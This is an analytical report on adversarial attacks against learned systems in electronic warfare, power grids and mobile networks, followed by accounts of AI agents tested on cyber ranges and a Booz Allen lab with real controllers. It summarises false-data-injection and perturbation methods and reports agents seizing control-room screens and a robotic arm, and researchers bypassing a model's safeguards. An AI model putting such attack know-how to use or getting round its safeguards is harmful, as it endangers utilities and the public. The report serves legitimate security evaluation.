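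Later experiments weaken the argument that simpler methods work better. Smailes and colleagues tested computed satellite jamming that needed far less power than noise jamming, and an attacker who transmits at lower power is harder to locate. Gazit and colleagues' attack on a drone detector also worked over radio. RAND's objection about access still applies, because the attackers in both experiments knew a great deal about the target models.

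RAND also expected most attacks to work only once, since a defender who discovers one can retrain the model against it. The team compared this with the Second World War, when the advantage went to the side that noticed sooner that an EW device had stopped working and replaced it faster. They estimated that installing a software update would take hours. That looks optimistic for an aircraft, since Vedula and colleagues found that updates in the US Air Force were far slower.

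### The US Navy's interest in cognitive systems

The US Navy paid for research on the threat. The Navy SBIR/STTR Transition Program's *Defeating Cognitive Sensors* describes cognitive systems that train continuously while operating. It calls for ways to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's training algorithms and to protect American systems from the same deception, and suggests that designers consider "undetectable adversarial training techniques". The Navy was therefore interested in corrupting what an opponent's system learns as well as in fooling a finished model.

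The company Vadum was developing more defensive software under this project. The software takes summaries of received pulses, groups those from the same jammer and infers how the jammer behaves. It then suggests a protective measure to the radar, observes the jammer's reaction and records whether the measure worked. A radar could use this record to detect that a jammer adapts, and later to predict what the jammer will do next.

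The contract ended in September 2023. Vadum planned to raise the software from readiness level 4, roughly a laboratory demonstration, to level 6, a prototype tested in realistic conditions. The Navy's summary does not say whether Vadum succeeded. It does say that thousands of US radars "may be vulnerable to cognitive electronic attack", but this is weak evidence of a known flaw because it appears in a passage about the size of Vadum's potential market.

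### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, first approached the problem through its *GARD* programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). GARD aimed to defend against broad categories of attack, because existing defences tended to stop only particular methods. Its researchers released the Armory virtual testbed, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a dataset of physical patches for fooling image detectors, and training material on how defences fail. DARPA lists these tools without giving figures for how much protection they add.

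GARD was due to finish in the 2024 fiscal year. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office, which could adapt them for military use. This transfer does not show that any EW system uses them.

SABER, which DARPA presented to potential contractors in March 2025, tests whole military systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most attack demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model. SABER pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack systems that the US could deploy within one to three years. The team may combine physical objects, adversarial perturbations, cyberattacks and EW.

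Bastian, who managed the programme, planned two nine-month exercises with four experiments each. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle by disturbing its perception. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team must deal with several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about its target, to measure how much access matters. Both conditions address weaknesses in the laboratory evidence.

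SABER scores the red team's effectiveness, R, by the harm it does and the time and cost of doing it:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are time and cost on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. If an attack slows a vehicle from 10 km/h to 4 km/h, P is 0.4. If T is 0.5 and C is 0.6, equal weights give a denominator of 0.5, and R is 2. An attack that slows the vehicle to 1 km/h with the same T and C raises R to 2.5. Bastian's goal was for the last experiment in each exercise to score 40% above the first.

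For the drone exercise, Bastian's slides define P as the rate of failed missions divided by the rate of successful ones, which would make R fall as the attack improved. The score makes sense only if the numerator is the success rate under attack.

In February 2026 DARPA announced a $3.9 million SABER contract with BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware, a software company, announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. DARPA's public accounts of SABER describe plans but give no results, and part of the work is classified. Even good results would apply only indirectly to cognitive EW, because the red team uses EW as one of its weapons, and its targets are vehicles and drones that use sensors to navigate.

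### Whether anyone has attacked a system in service

DARPA's *SABER* summary states that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA, the Navy and RAND do not describe any case in which an enemy used an adversarial perturbation, a backdoor or poisoned data against a fielded EW system.

The lack of publicly known attacks is weak evidence of safety. A crew whose receiver mislabels a radar may blame noise, an outdated library or a faulty antenna, and an air force that discovers an attack has good reason to keep it secret. If enemies had carried out five successful attacks and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. There may also have been few attacks because few learned systems are in service.

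Laboratory results do not establish that fielded systems are vulnerable either. The attackers in these experiments usually knew more about their targets than an enemy would, and a military receiver might respond differently to someone who knew less. The receiver's designers may also have combined the classifier with a library, other sensors or a human operator, any of which could catch the error.

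For the systems known to be in service, the evidence favors the view that enemies will not bother with adversarial attacks on machine learning. The Growler already jams radars with noise and false echoes and can fire missiles that home in on radars, and none of these methods requires knowledge of a neural network. Decoys and false echoes can deceive people and older equipment as well as classifiers. An air force that spends years studying an opponent's classifier may find that a software update has made the work useless.

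The opposing view is based on what militaries are buying. If the Growler's upgrade works as planned, the aircraft will rely on a trained model when it meets radars that are missing from its library, and the crew will have less to check the model's answer against. A wrong label may also go unnoticed for many missions, whereas ordinary jamming is easy to notice. Learned systems may also make ordinary jamming less useful, as with drones that no longer need a radio link, which would leave the model as the easier target.

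A trial could compare the two approaches by giving two red teams the same budget and transmitter power, and allowing only one to use computed perturbations. SABER will not make this comparison, because Bastian excluded traditional jamming and its effects from the programme.

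## Simulated attacks on machine learning in power and communications networks

Much of the research on attacks against civil networks uses public test grids and open network software, so outsiders can examine the target models closely, which they cannot do with an air force's classifiers. Nearly all of the attacks are simulated, and many of the target models are experimental.

### Where civil networks use trained models

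CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% for daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises them. A manipulated forecast could lead a company to schedule too little generation, but operators would notice the shortfall during the day and could call on reserves.

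Software that controls a power grid by itself is still mainly a research subject. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competition, which began in 2019, trained agents reroute power through a simulated grid by changing how its lines connect. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of this work, describes a significant gap between the test cases and real grids. Researchers have also trained many models to detect false meter readings, and most of the attack studies target these detectors.

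Mobile operators may be closer to handing control to trained models. The Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) standards let them install apps from different companies on a shared controller. Some apps respond to interference within a second, while slower ones decide which cells to switch off to save power. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) described O-RAN adoption as impending. Radios built entirely from neural networks are further from use. Satellite-navigation receivers can already check for implausible jumps in time, position or signal strength, and researchers are training models to recognise subtler forgeries.

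### False data in a power grid

A grid's control centre cannot measure everything directly, so it runs a state estimator, a program that works out the voltages across the network from meter readings. In the simplest version, the readings follow

z = Hx + e

where z lists the readings, x is the state of the grid, H describes how each reading depends on that state, and e is meter error. The estimator finds the state x̂ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the residual, r = z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate cannot explain. A large residual suggests a faulty meter, and the software raises an alarm.

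Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker who knows H can change the readings without changing the residual. The attacker picks a false shift in the state, c, and adds Hc to the readings. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what it was before the attack.

Suppose two meters measure the same flow and both read 10. If an attacker raises one reading to 12, the best estimate is 11 and each meter differs from it by 1. If the attacker raises both to 12, the estimate is 12 and both meters match it. A third meter that the attacker could not reach would still read 10. The estimate would then be 11.3, and the meters would differ from it by 0.7, 0.7 and 1.3. Protecting a few well-placed meters can therefore expose the attack.

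None of this depends on machine learning. The false readings deceive the estimator, much as a false echo deceives a radar, because a real flow of 12 would produce the same numbers. Estimators on real grids are somewhat harder to deceive because the readings depend nonlinearly on the voltages and a large shift leaves some residual. The attacker also has to alter every reading that the shift affects.

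### Fooling a trained detector of false data

False readings that pass the residual check can still show unusual patterns, such as a suburb's demand peaking at three in the morning. Detectors are trained to flag such patterns, so an attacker has to get past them as well as the residual check.

*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) explains why attack methods from image recognition do poorly here. As a one-step gradient attack was made stronger, it set off the ordinary residual alarm before it was strong enough to fool the trained detector often. To avoid the alarm, the perturbation must match a possible change in the grid, which leaves the attacker much less freedom. In the two-meter example, the attacker can only move both readings together.

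More elaborate attacks start with false data that already passes the residual check and adjust it until it also evades the trained detector. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, raising the chance of evasion generally weakens the original deception. For example, an attacker who wanted operators to see a flow of 12 might have to settle for 11.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who has taken over the sensors at some sites and can read and change only their data. The attacker does not know the layout of the grid or the detector. The attack software learns from past readings roughly how power flows vary with voltages. It then trains a neural network to produce changes that a second neural network cannot distinguish from normal operation.

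The team tested the attack on the IEEE 300-bus system, a standard simulated grid with 300 connection points, using a year of hourly demand data from the US grid operator PJM. They placed sensors at 87 of the points and tuned ten trained detectors to a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

| Sensor sites under the attacker's control | Attacks missed, average of ten detectors | Errors in local demand, as a share of total demand |
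|---|---|---|
| 9 | 82.35% | 16.14% |
| 26 | 87.88% | 19.73% |
| 52 | 88.56% | 22.83% |
| 87 | 78.31% | 30.55% |

The result is more worrying because the detectors had trained on examples of this attack and seven others. Detectors that also check whether readings obey the physics of the grid did far better against older attacks. One of those older attacks evaded an ordinary detector about 90% of the time and its physics-based version 12% of the time. The new attack still evaded the best detector 74% of the time.

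The last column counts errors in demand in both directions, so wrongly moving 1 MW of demand from one town to another adds 2 MW. Across the four cases these errors averaged about 4.1 GW, but they nearly cancelled out, and the estimate of total demand was off by only about 30 MW. A false picture of where demand lies could still lead operators to overload a line. Islam and colleagues did not simulate how the grid's generators would respond.

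An attack would also be harder to hide for days than for an hour. At the measured false-alarm rate, a typical detector raises about 1.3 alarms on a normal day, compared with nearly four under attack. A single alarm is weak evidence of an attack, but operators who tracked the rate might notice the increase within a week.

Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, found that some learned attacks produce readings with too little random error. A network trained to reproduce meter readings learns the predictable part and averages out the random errors. If genuine meters read 10.1 and 9.9, the fabricated readings might be 12.00 and 12.00. The ordinary check flags only residuals that are too large, and it caught at most 5% of three types of learned attack. When the team also flagged residuals that were too small, they caught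 89% to 99% on test grids with 14 and 118 connection points. About 4% of normal readings set off false alarms.

This defence needs no new equipment, but an attacker who knew about it could try adding artificial noise. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test this. Detection fell to about 70% in a test with correlated meter errors. The attack on the 300-bus grid might escape this defence, because it adds changes to real readings and could preserve their natural noise.

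Zografopoulos and colleagues favour changing the target from time to time, for example by slightly adjusting the electrical properties of power lines. Suppose a change makes the second meter in the earlier example read twice the flow, so that the correct readings are 10 and 20. An attacker who still adds 2 to each produces 12 and 22, which do not match any single flow. The attacker could learn the new relationship by watching long enough, so the operator would have to keep changing it, and each change has a cost.

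### Attacks on trained grid controllers

A controller that acts on false readings could affect the grid directly, but research on this is less developed. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) disturbed the readings that a trained agent received while it managed a simulated grid with 14 connection points, and mapped which readings of generation, demand and line flow were most vulnerable. The 2025 survey's experiments on a test grid of the same size confirmed that agents struggle under adversarial conditions.

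Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a voltage controller against gradient attacks designed with full knowledge of the controller. In simulations of local power networks with many small generators, it kept voltages stable under attack. This result is encouraging, but the studies of radio classifiers found that adversarial training helps most against attacks similar to those used in training.

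### Misleading a mobile network's controller

Gajjar and colleagues attacked two O-RAN apps. Their attacker controls another app that runs on the same controller and can alter shared data. The attacker trains a surrogate model by observing the target's decisions. One target app examines a spectrogram to decide whether a jammer is interfering with the network. A universal perturbation reduced the app's accuracy to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

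The team also measured the attack's effect on a working LTE/5G test network with a jammer. Normally the network adapts how it encodes data when the app reports interference. During the attack, the app failed to detect the interference and the network kept a fixed encoding, so transmission errors rose and throughput fell. Computing a separate perturbation for each spectrogram took 1.4 to 4 seconds on the larger surrogates, even with the fastest method. That was too slow for an app that must respond within a second, so the successful attack used one universal perturbation.

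The other target switches off lightly used cells to save power. In an emulator, the attack made it turn off two of six extra-capacity cells at a busy time. Phones moved to the cell that covers the whole area, and the added load slowed service but did not cut it off.

*Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who runs one of a network's cells and falsifies its performance reports to attract more phones, perhaps because payments to cell operators depend on how many users they serve. In a simulated network connected to real O-RAN software, the cell received 248.5% more phones than it otherwise would have, so a cell due to serve 10 would get about 35. A detector trained on normal reports was 99.2% accurate on the simulated attacks.

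A jammer can mislead a controller without access to it. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) simulates a controller that learns by trial to divide 11 blocks of radio capacity among three services. Broadband needs five blocks, urgent messages three and sensors one. The jammer, which can jam at most five blocks, learned to leave broadband mostly alone and disrupt the other two services, which together need only four. Both then often missed their service guarantees, and they recovered more slowly than broadband after the jamming stopped.

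A missed guarantee can be much less serious than an outage. The network must deliver 95% of urgent requests over the last 20 time slots, which contain about eight such requests on average. If one of eight is lost, the share falls to 87.5%, and the guarantee can remain unmet for up to 20 slots. Tashman and Cherkaoui compared the network with and without the attack, but their comparison does not separate the messages that the jammer blocked directly from those lost because the controller had learned the wrong behavior.

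### Radios built from neural networks

A wireless autoencoder replaces the separate stages of a conventional radio with two neural networks trained together, one to turn a message into a signal and the other to recover the message from the received signal. Sadeghi and Larsson, who had made the first attacks on modulation classifiers, reported in 2019 that a perturbation computed to cause errors could harm such a system more than ordinary jamming.

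*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) extended this to several attackers at once. It simulated four attackers with 16 antennas each, each targeting a different receiver. One network sets the attackers' power so that stray interference does not give them away. Another generates a perturbation suited to the path between attacker and receiver. The combined attack caused decoding errors more often than five other methods and changed the received signal the least.

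These rankings do not measure how much throughput a real network would lose. The attackers transmit in sync with the sender and know the receivers' positions and the estimated paths to them. The researchers counted an attack as a success if the receiver decoded the message wrongly and the attacker stayed within its power limit, so the successes include any messages that noise alone would have spoiled. They judged stealth by how closely the attacked signal resembled the clean one, without running a detector. Generating the perturbing signals took 0.57 seconds on average, whereas the path to a moving receiver can change within milliseconds. Most radios still use conventional processing stages, so the work is mainly a warning to designers.

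### False satellite time

Many mobile networks and power grids set their clocks by navigation satellites. Neighbouring mobile cells often send and receive on the same frequency, switching between the two in unison, so their clocks must agree to within a few microseconds. If counterfeit satellite signals push one cell's clock further off, that cell transmits while its neighbours are receiving and drowns out the signals from their phones.

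Grid operators use precise time to compare voltages at distant points. Instruments called phasor measurement units record the phase angle of the voltage at each point at the same instant, and the difference between two angles indicates how much power flows between the points. On a grid with frequency f, a clock error t shifts the measured angle by

360° × f × t

At 50 Hz, a timing error of 100 microseconds shifts the measured phase angle by 1.8 degrees. If the true phase angle difference between the two ends of a line is 10 degrees, the control centre sees 11.8. Power flow is roughly proportional to the sine of this difference, so it appears 18% higher than it is.

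The residual check may catch this error. A substation calculates the power leaving it from the angle between its own voltage and current. A clock error shifts both by the same amount, so the substation still reports the true flow, which contradicts the false angle.

A receiver that recognises a false signal can ignore it and rely on its own oscillator for a while. A good forgery is harder to notice than ordinary jamming, which causes an obvious loss of signal, so detection matters more. Trained detectors can look for signs such as unusual signal strength or distortion where the real and false signals overlap. Researchers often test them on the Texas Spoofing Test Battery, a small public set of recorded attacks from the University of Texas at Austin. A model that scores well can recognise attacks similar to those recorded, but the score doesn't measure how it would perform against a false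 signal designed to fool it or with an antenna in different surroundings.

False alarms are another obstacle. A detector that checks once a second and misjudges 0.1% of genuine signals raises about 86 false alarms a day. Waiting for ten alarms in a row would remove nearly all of them if the errors were independent. The delay of about ten seconds is acceptable against a slow attack, since a clock that drifts by 10 nanoseconds a second takes 150 seconds to reach an error of 1.5 microseconds. A sudden jump would do harm sooner, but a simple comparison with the local oscillator should reveal it.

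### From a wrong output to an outage

The attacks on grid detectors end with a false estimate, and several more things have to go wrong before customers lose power. Protective relays at substations measure current and voltage locally and open a breaker if a line is dangerously overloaded. They do not use the control centre's estimate, so false data sent to the control centre cannot disable them. But they protect equipment by disconnecting it, which can itself cut off customers.

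Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 MW. False readings lead the operators to believe that each is carrying 45 MW, when the true figure is 60. Nothing happens until one line fails. The operators expected the other to carry 90 MW, but it has to carry 120, so its relay disconnects it, turning an ordinary fault into an outage.

Bad information contributed to a very large blackout in August 2003, without any attacker. A US utility's alarm software failed and the regional coordinator's state estimator was not working properly, so operators did not realise how stressed the grid had become as lines sagged into trees and shut down. The blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Bad information was not the only cause, since the grid was also losing lines.

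Operators who treat a model's output as advice can compare it with other readings, call a substation or ask a neighbouring utility. A controller that acts within a second leaves no time for these checks, so engineers have to limit its actions in advance. For example, a rule that keeps at least half of an area's cells on would cap the damage if an attacker manipulated the data used by a power-saving app. These limits must not depend on data the attacker can change.

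The access these methods require is a further reason to doubt that attackers would use them to cause a blackout. An intruder who can rewrite readings from nine substations might also be able to send commands to their breakers, which would cut power more directly. False readings would then be more useful for hiding the intrusion or delaying repairs. Jamming and false satellite signals need no intrusion, so they are easier to attempt, but each transmitter affects only receivers in its range.

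## Controlled tests of AI agents against industrial systems

An intruder who can command a breaker has little need to deceive the software that monitors it. Several testers have therefore had AI agents try to break into a network and take over its equipment, on cyber ranges and in one laboratory with real controllers. In these tests, a program called a harness passes the model's commands to a computer on the test network and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next command. This continues until the model reaches its goal or runs out of budget, which testers often set in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

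The conditions of a test affect the result as much as the model does. The agent may start inside or outside the network, with or without a stolen password. A person may correct its mistakes, and staff may try to remove it from the network.

### A competition in 2025

In 2025 the industrial security company Dragos held a 48-hour online contest in which more than 1,000 teams solved puzzles about attacks on operational technology (OT). Alias Robotics, which sells AI security software, entered an agent called CAI. The company reported that CAI solved 32 of the 34 puzzles and was in first place after about seven hours. CAI finished sixth, even though the company stopped its automated work halfway through the contest.

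Contestants had to find hidden answers in malware, recorded network traffic and other files. They did not have to take over a working plant, and no defender interfered. CAI's score suggests that an agent could already do much of an OT analyst's investigative work at a competitive speed. But unlike a contestant, who can skip a difficult puzzle, an intruder who gets stuck at a firewall can go no further.

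### Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built two cyber ranges to see whether agents could link many steps. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

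Agents start both ranges with network access and work without human help. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but that it could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of that range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same way, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

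These failures were weak evidence of the models' skill with OT, as AISI pointed out. Suppose a range has two office-network steps followed by five control-system steps. An agent that passes each office step one time in ten and each control step nine times in ten will complete 0.1² × 0.9⁵ = 0.6% of its attempts. If the two success rates are swapped, the agent will complete about 0.001%. Both agents would almost certainly fail all of ten attempts, although the first is very good at the industrial part. A tester could distinguish the two agents by starting some attempts inside the control network.

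A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed The Last Ones in six, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Because the model had to get through the control-system steps to finish Cooling Tower, its three successes are better evidence of OT skill than the earlier failures were of a lack of it.

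Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An attacker who could keep trying would not need a high rate. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵), but only if the failed attempts go unnoticed, as they do on a test range with no defenders.

The jump between April and May also shows how much a product can change while keeping the same name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a similar confusion, in which people found GPT-5.5 about equal to Mythos Preview but had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The later version was much better at developing exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of a flaw.

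Even the May result is now fairly old. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measured length by the time a human expert would need. At that pace, models would be able to complete tasks about 2.4 times longer after six months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already ahead of the trend. But the tasks test skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into web applications, so the trend does not measure progress on industrial equipment.

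### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and, despite its name, contains no power plant or industrial equipment. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

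According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the main difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route for the agent to find and gave the network stronger security controls. These included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automatic protection software on the computers (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

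The agent started on a computer loaded with standard security-testing tools. It could reach the network but had no password for the company's systems. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division. It received no other guidance or help.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
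| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 an hour to run, so GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage came from finishing sooner. It succeeded in all twelve runs but may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do as well about one time in twenty.

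How the models solved the range may matter more for industrial systems than the number of runs. AISI found that they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not observed in its earlier ranges. An agent that only replays known techniques would struggle with the old and unusual equipment found in many plants. Experimenting gives an agent a better chance, but it can easily break live equipment or attract attention.

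The models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such tasks.
- The range had no security staff, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had disabled a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
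- A mistake in the setup of the range's router let the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

The router mistake weakens the claim that the models beat a hardened network from the outside, because they skipped a stage AISI had meant them to face. But the mistake was accidental, and real companies also misconfigure their routers, which gives an attacker who finds the error the same head start.

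The effect of the safeguards is harder to judge. AISI's results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released models. They are more relevant to an attacker who bypasses the safeguards or has a comparable model without any. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards.

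Some of the test's limits may have made the models look weaker than they are. Zorz reports AISI's view that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. The range also differed from most company networks in ways that could help or hinder an intruder. It was small, had no real users or outdated equipment, and used no cloud services.

Zero Energy and Cooling Tower test different parts of a route into a utility. In April, Mythos Preview failed to get past the office part of Cooling Tower. By November, two other models could get through the much better protected office network in Zero Energy. That result doesn't show that they could continue into the control system, because the goal of Zero Energy was to take over Windows computers. The models never had to understand how a pump works, cross into an OT network or give a controller a command it would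 accept.

### Real controllers and a robotic arm

Booz Allen, an American consulting and defence company, tested that part of the route on physical equipment in October 2026. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, contains hundreds of IT and OT devices arranged like a manufacturing plant's network, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors, a robotic arm and a SCADA system, the software that operators use to monitor and control a plant. The company isolated the lab equipment from outside networks.

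Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that frontier AI models met all eight objectives. They mapped the network, wrote working exploits and moved from the office systems into the systems that ran production. In the final test, they found a robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. Booz Allen told the models which ranges of network addresses belonged to the test but gave them no engineering documents, code or advice about operational technology (OT).

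In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control network. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) gives the same figure. That run may not be typical. On Zero Energy, the fastest run took about a third of the median time. But even if a typical run in Booz Allen's laboratory took three times as long as this one, it would last less than an hour.

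"Eight out of eight" is also a count of objectives met rather than a success rate. An objective would count as met whether the model succeeded on its first attempt or its tenth. AISI's result of three out of ten for Cooling Tower is less impressive but more informative about the model's reliability.

Booz Allen's rules required a model to get a person's approval before doing anything physical, so the models did not carry out the whole attack without people. In a real attack, nobody would be there to veto a command that was likely to fail or give the intruder away. The rule was a sensible precaution with a robotic arm in the room, and approving an action is different from telling the model how to perform it.

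In one test in the trial, a model working with unfamiliar equipment tried to change what operators saw on their screens but edited the wrong version of the display. It noticed that nothing had changed, found the version in use and took over the control room screens. It also discovered that a single SCADA gateway had open connections to 14 OT devices, including every PLC it had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway might be able to send commands to all of them and falsify the operators' screens.

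This ability matters because an intruder often has to deceive the operators to cause lasting damage. But taking over a whole screen alerts them immediately. To hide an attack, the intruder would have to show believable readings for as long as it lasted. In the earlier example of a 5-metre water tank, the false level would have to rise and fall as the pump switched on and off, and agree with the flow through the pipes.

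Another model identified a protective relay as critical to safety and worked out how to pose as a device that the relay was trying to contact. Under the right conditions, this might have given the model control of the relay. Because this was a conditional plan, it is weaker evidence than the movement of the arm.

Firewalls, separate network zones and security software slowed the models or flagged some of their activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting kept a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often worked around these obstacles. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. Their main advantage was speed, since one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

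The result depends on how the laboratory was set up, because the attacks relied on default passwords. A plant that had changed its passwords would be harder to attack, but it is unclear how much harder, since the models also wrote exploits. Many OT protocols date from a time when engineers assumed that anyone on the network was entitled to be there, and changing passwords does not protect a controller that accepts commands without one.

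By moving the arm, the model proved that it could operate a machine it had found by itself, but independent protection like the water tank's cut-off switch might have stopped it from breaking the machine or keeping a plant shut. Booz Allen's laboratory also represented a factory on one site, whereas a water company has pumps and valves spread over a region. An intruder might have to control several of them at once to cut off a town.

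### The same company's test on an office network

In August 2026 Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on an office network. The trial included no industrial equipment, but it gives more detail about how far each model got. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that each model operated an attacking computer without human direction and repeated each test. The company scored the models from the network's logs, so a model got no credit for falsely claiming success.

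Four models gained full control of the network. Another four moved from one computer to others, and all but one of the models tested broke in at least once. Only Claude Mythos completed the attack both with and without a stolen password, and it succeeded in every attempt with the password. The network had sensors to detect intrusions, but these do not replace staff who respond to them.

Booz Allen also found that a better harness could make up for a weaker model. A Claude Sonnet model with a harness built for attacks performed about as well as Mythos. The 18 rankings came from tests without such a harness, so they may understate what a determined group could do with a cheaper model. The same applies to other tests in which a model fails with simple tools.

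Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the company's security monitoring services and Chantilly laboratory. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that the company also promoted methods for defending against AI attackers and a new AI security product when it published the August results. Results that alarm a utility's managers may help sell these products and services. This interest doesn't imply that the company invented its findings, and a moving arm is easy to film. Still, it would be useful for another laboratory to repeat the trial and publish every attempt, including the failures.

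AISI has no security product to sell, but SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers ready-made and custom ranges to companies that test models. The page quotes AISI thanking SpecterOps for its help. SpecterOps benefits if demand for harder ranges grows, though a range that the models solved at the first attempt does not obviously help it win customers.

### Planning an attack without carrying it out

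The industrial security company Frenos, which sells assessments of OT networks, tested only whether models could plan an attack. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to specific objectives. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which required a complete plan. The models did not have to break into anything, and no defender could interfere.

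Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of their attempts. Three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), the best non-American one scored 36.2% and the best American one scored 5.2%. If each model made 252 attempts, chance would typically shift a score by three percentage points or less, which is too little to explain these gaps.

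An open-weight model unexpectedly beat three supposedly leading ones, possibly because some models refused tasks. In Booz Allen's August test, OpenAI's general model declined to carry out a stealthy attack, but a version tuned for cybersecurity accepted the same task. If refusals lowered some of Frenos's scores, those scores measure safeguards as well as skill. Because Frenos did not name the models, outsiders cannot repeat the test or compare its results with AISI's.

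A plan is easier to produce than a working attack. If a plan has ten steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A tester who reads the plan and finds every step reasonable might still count the plan as a success. Frenos also supplied information that a real intruder would have to gather, which can take a long time and cause trouble in an OT network.

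A test of planning can also underestimate an agent. The model that edited the wrong operator screen in Booz Allen's laboratory would have failed if its first plan had been final, but it recovered because it could see the result. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that his researchers had used a relatively simple setup and that tools with more context and feedback could improve the scores. The share of attacks that would work could therefore be higher or lower than a 90% success rate at planning.

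Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against PLCs that water utilities and other industries use. Claude reportedly needed more than eight hours of human steering to adapt a known flaw. If so, the attack was AI-assisted, and the person had to know enough to tell when Claude had gone wrong.

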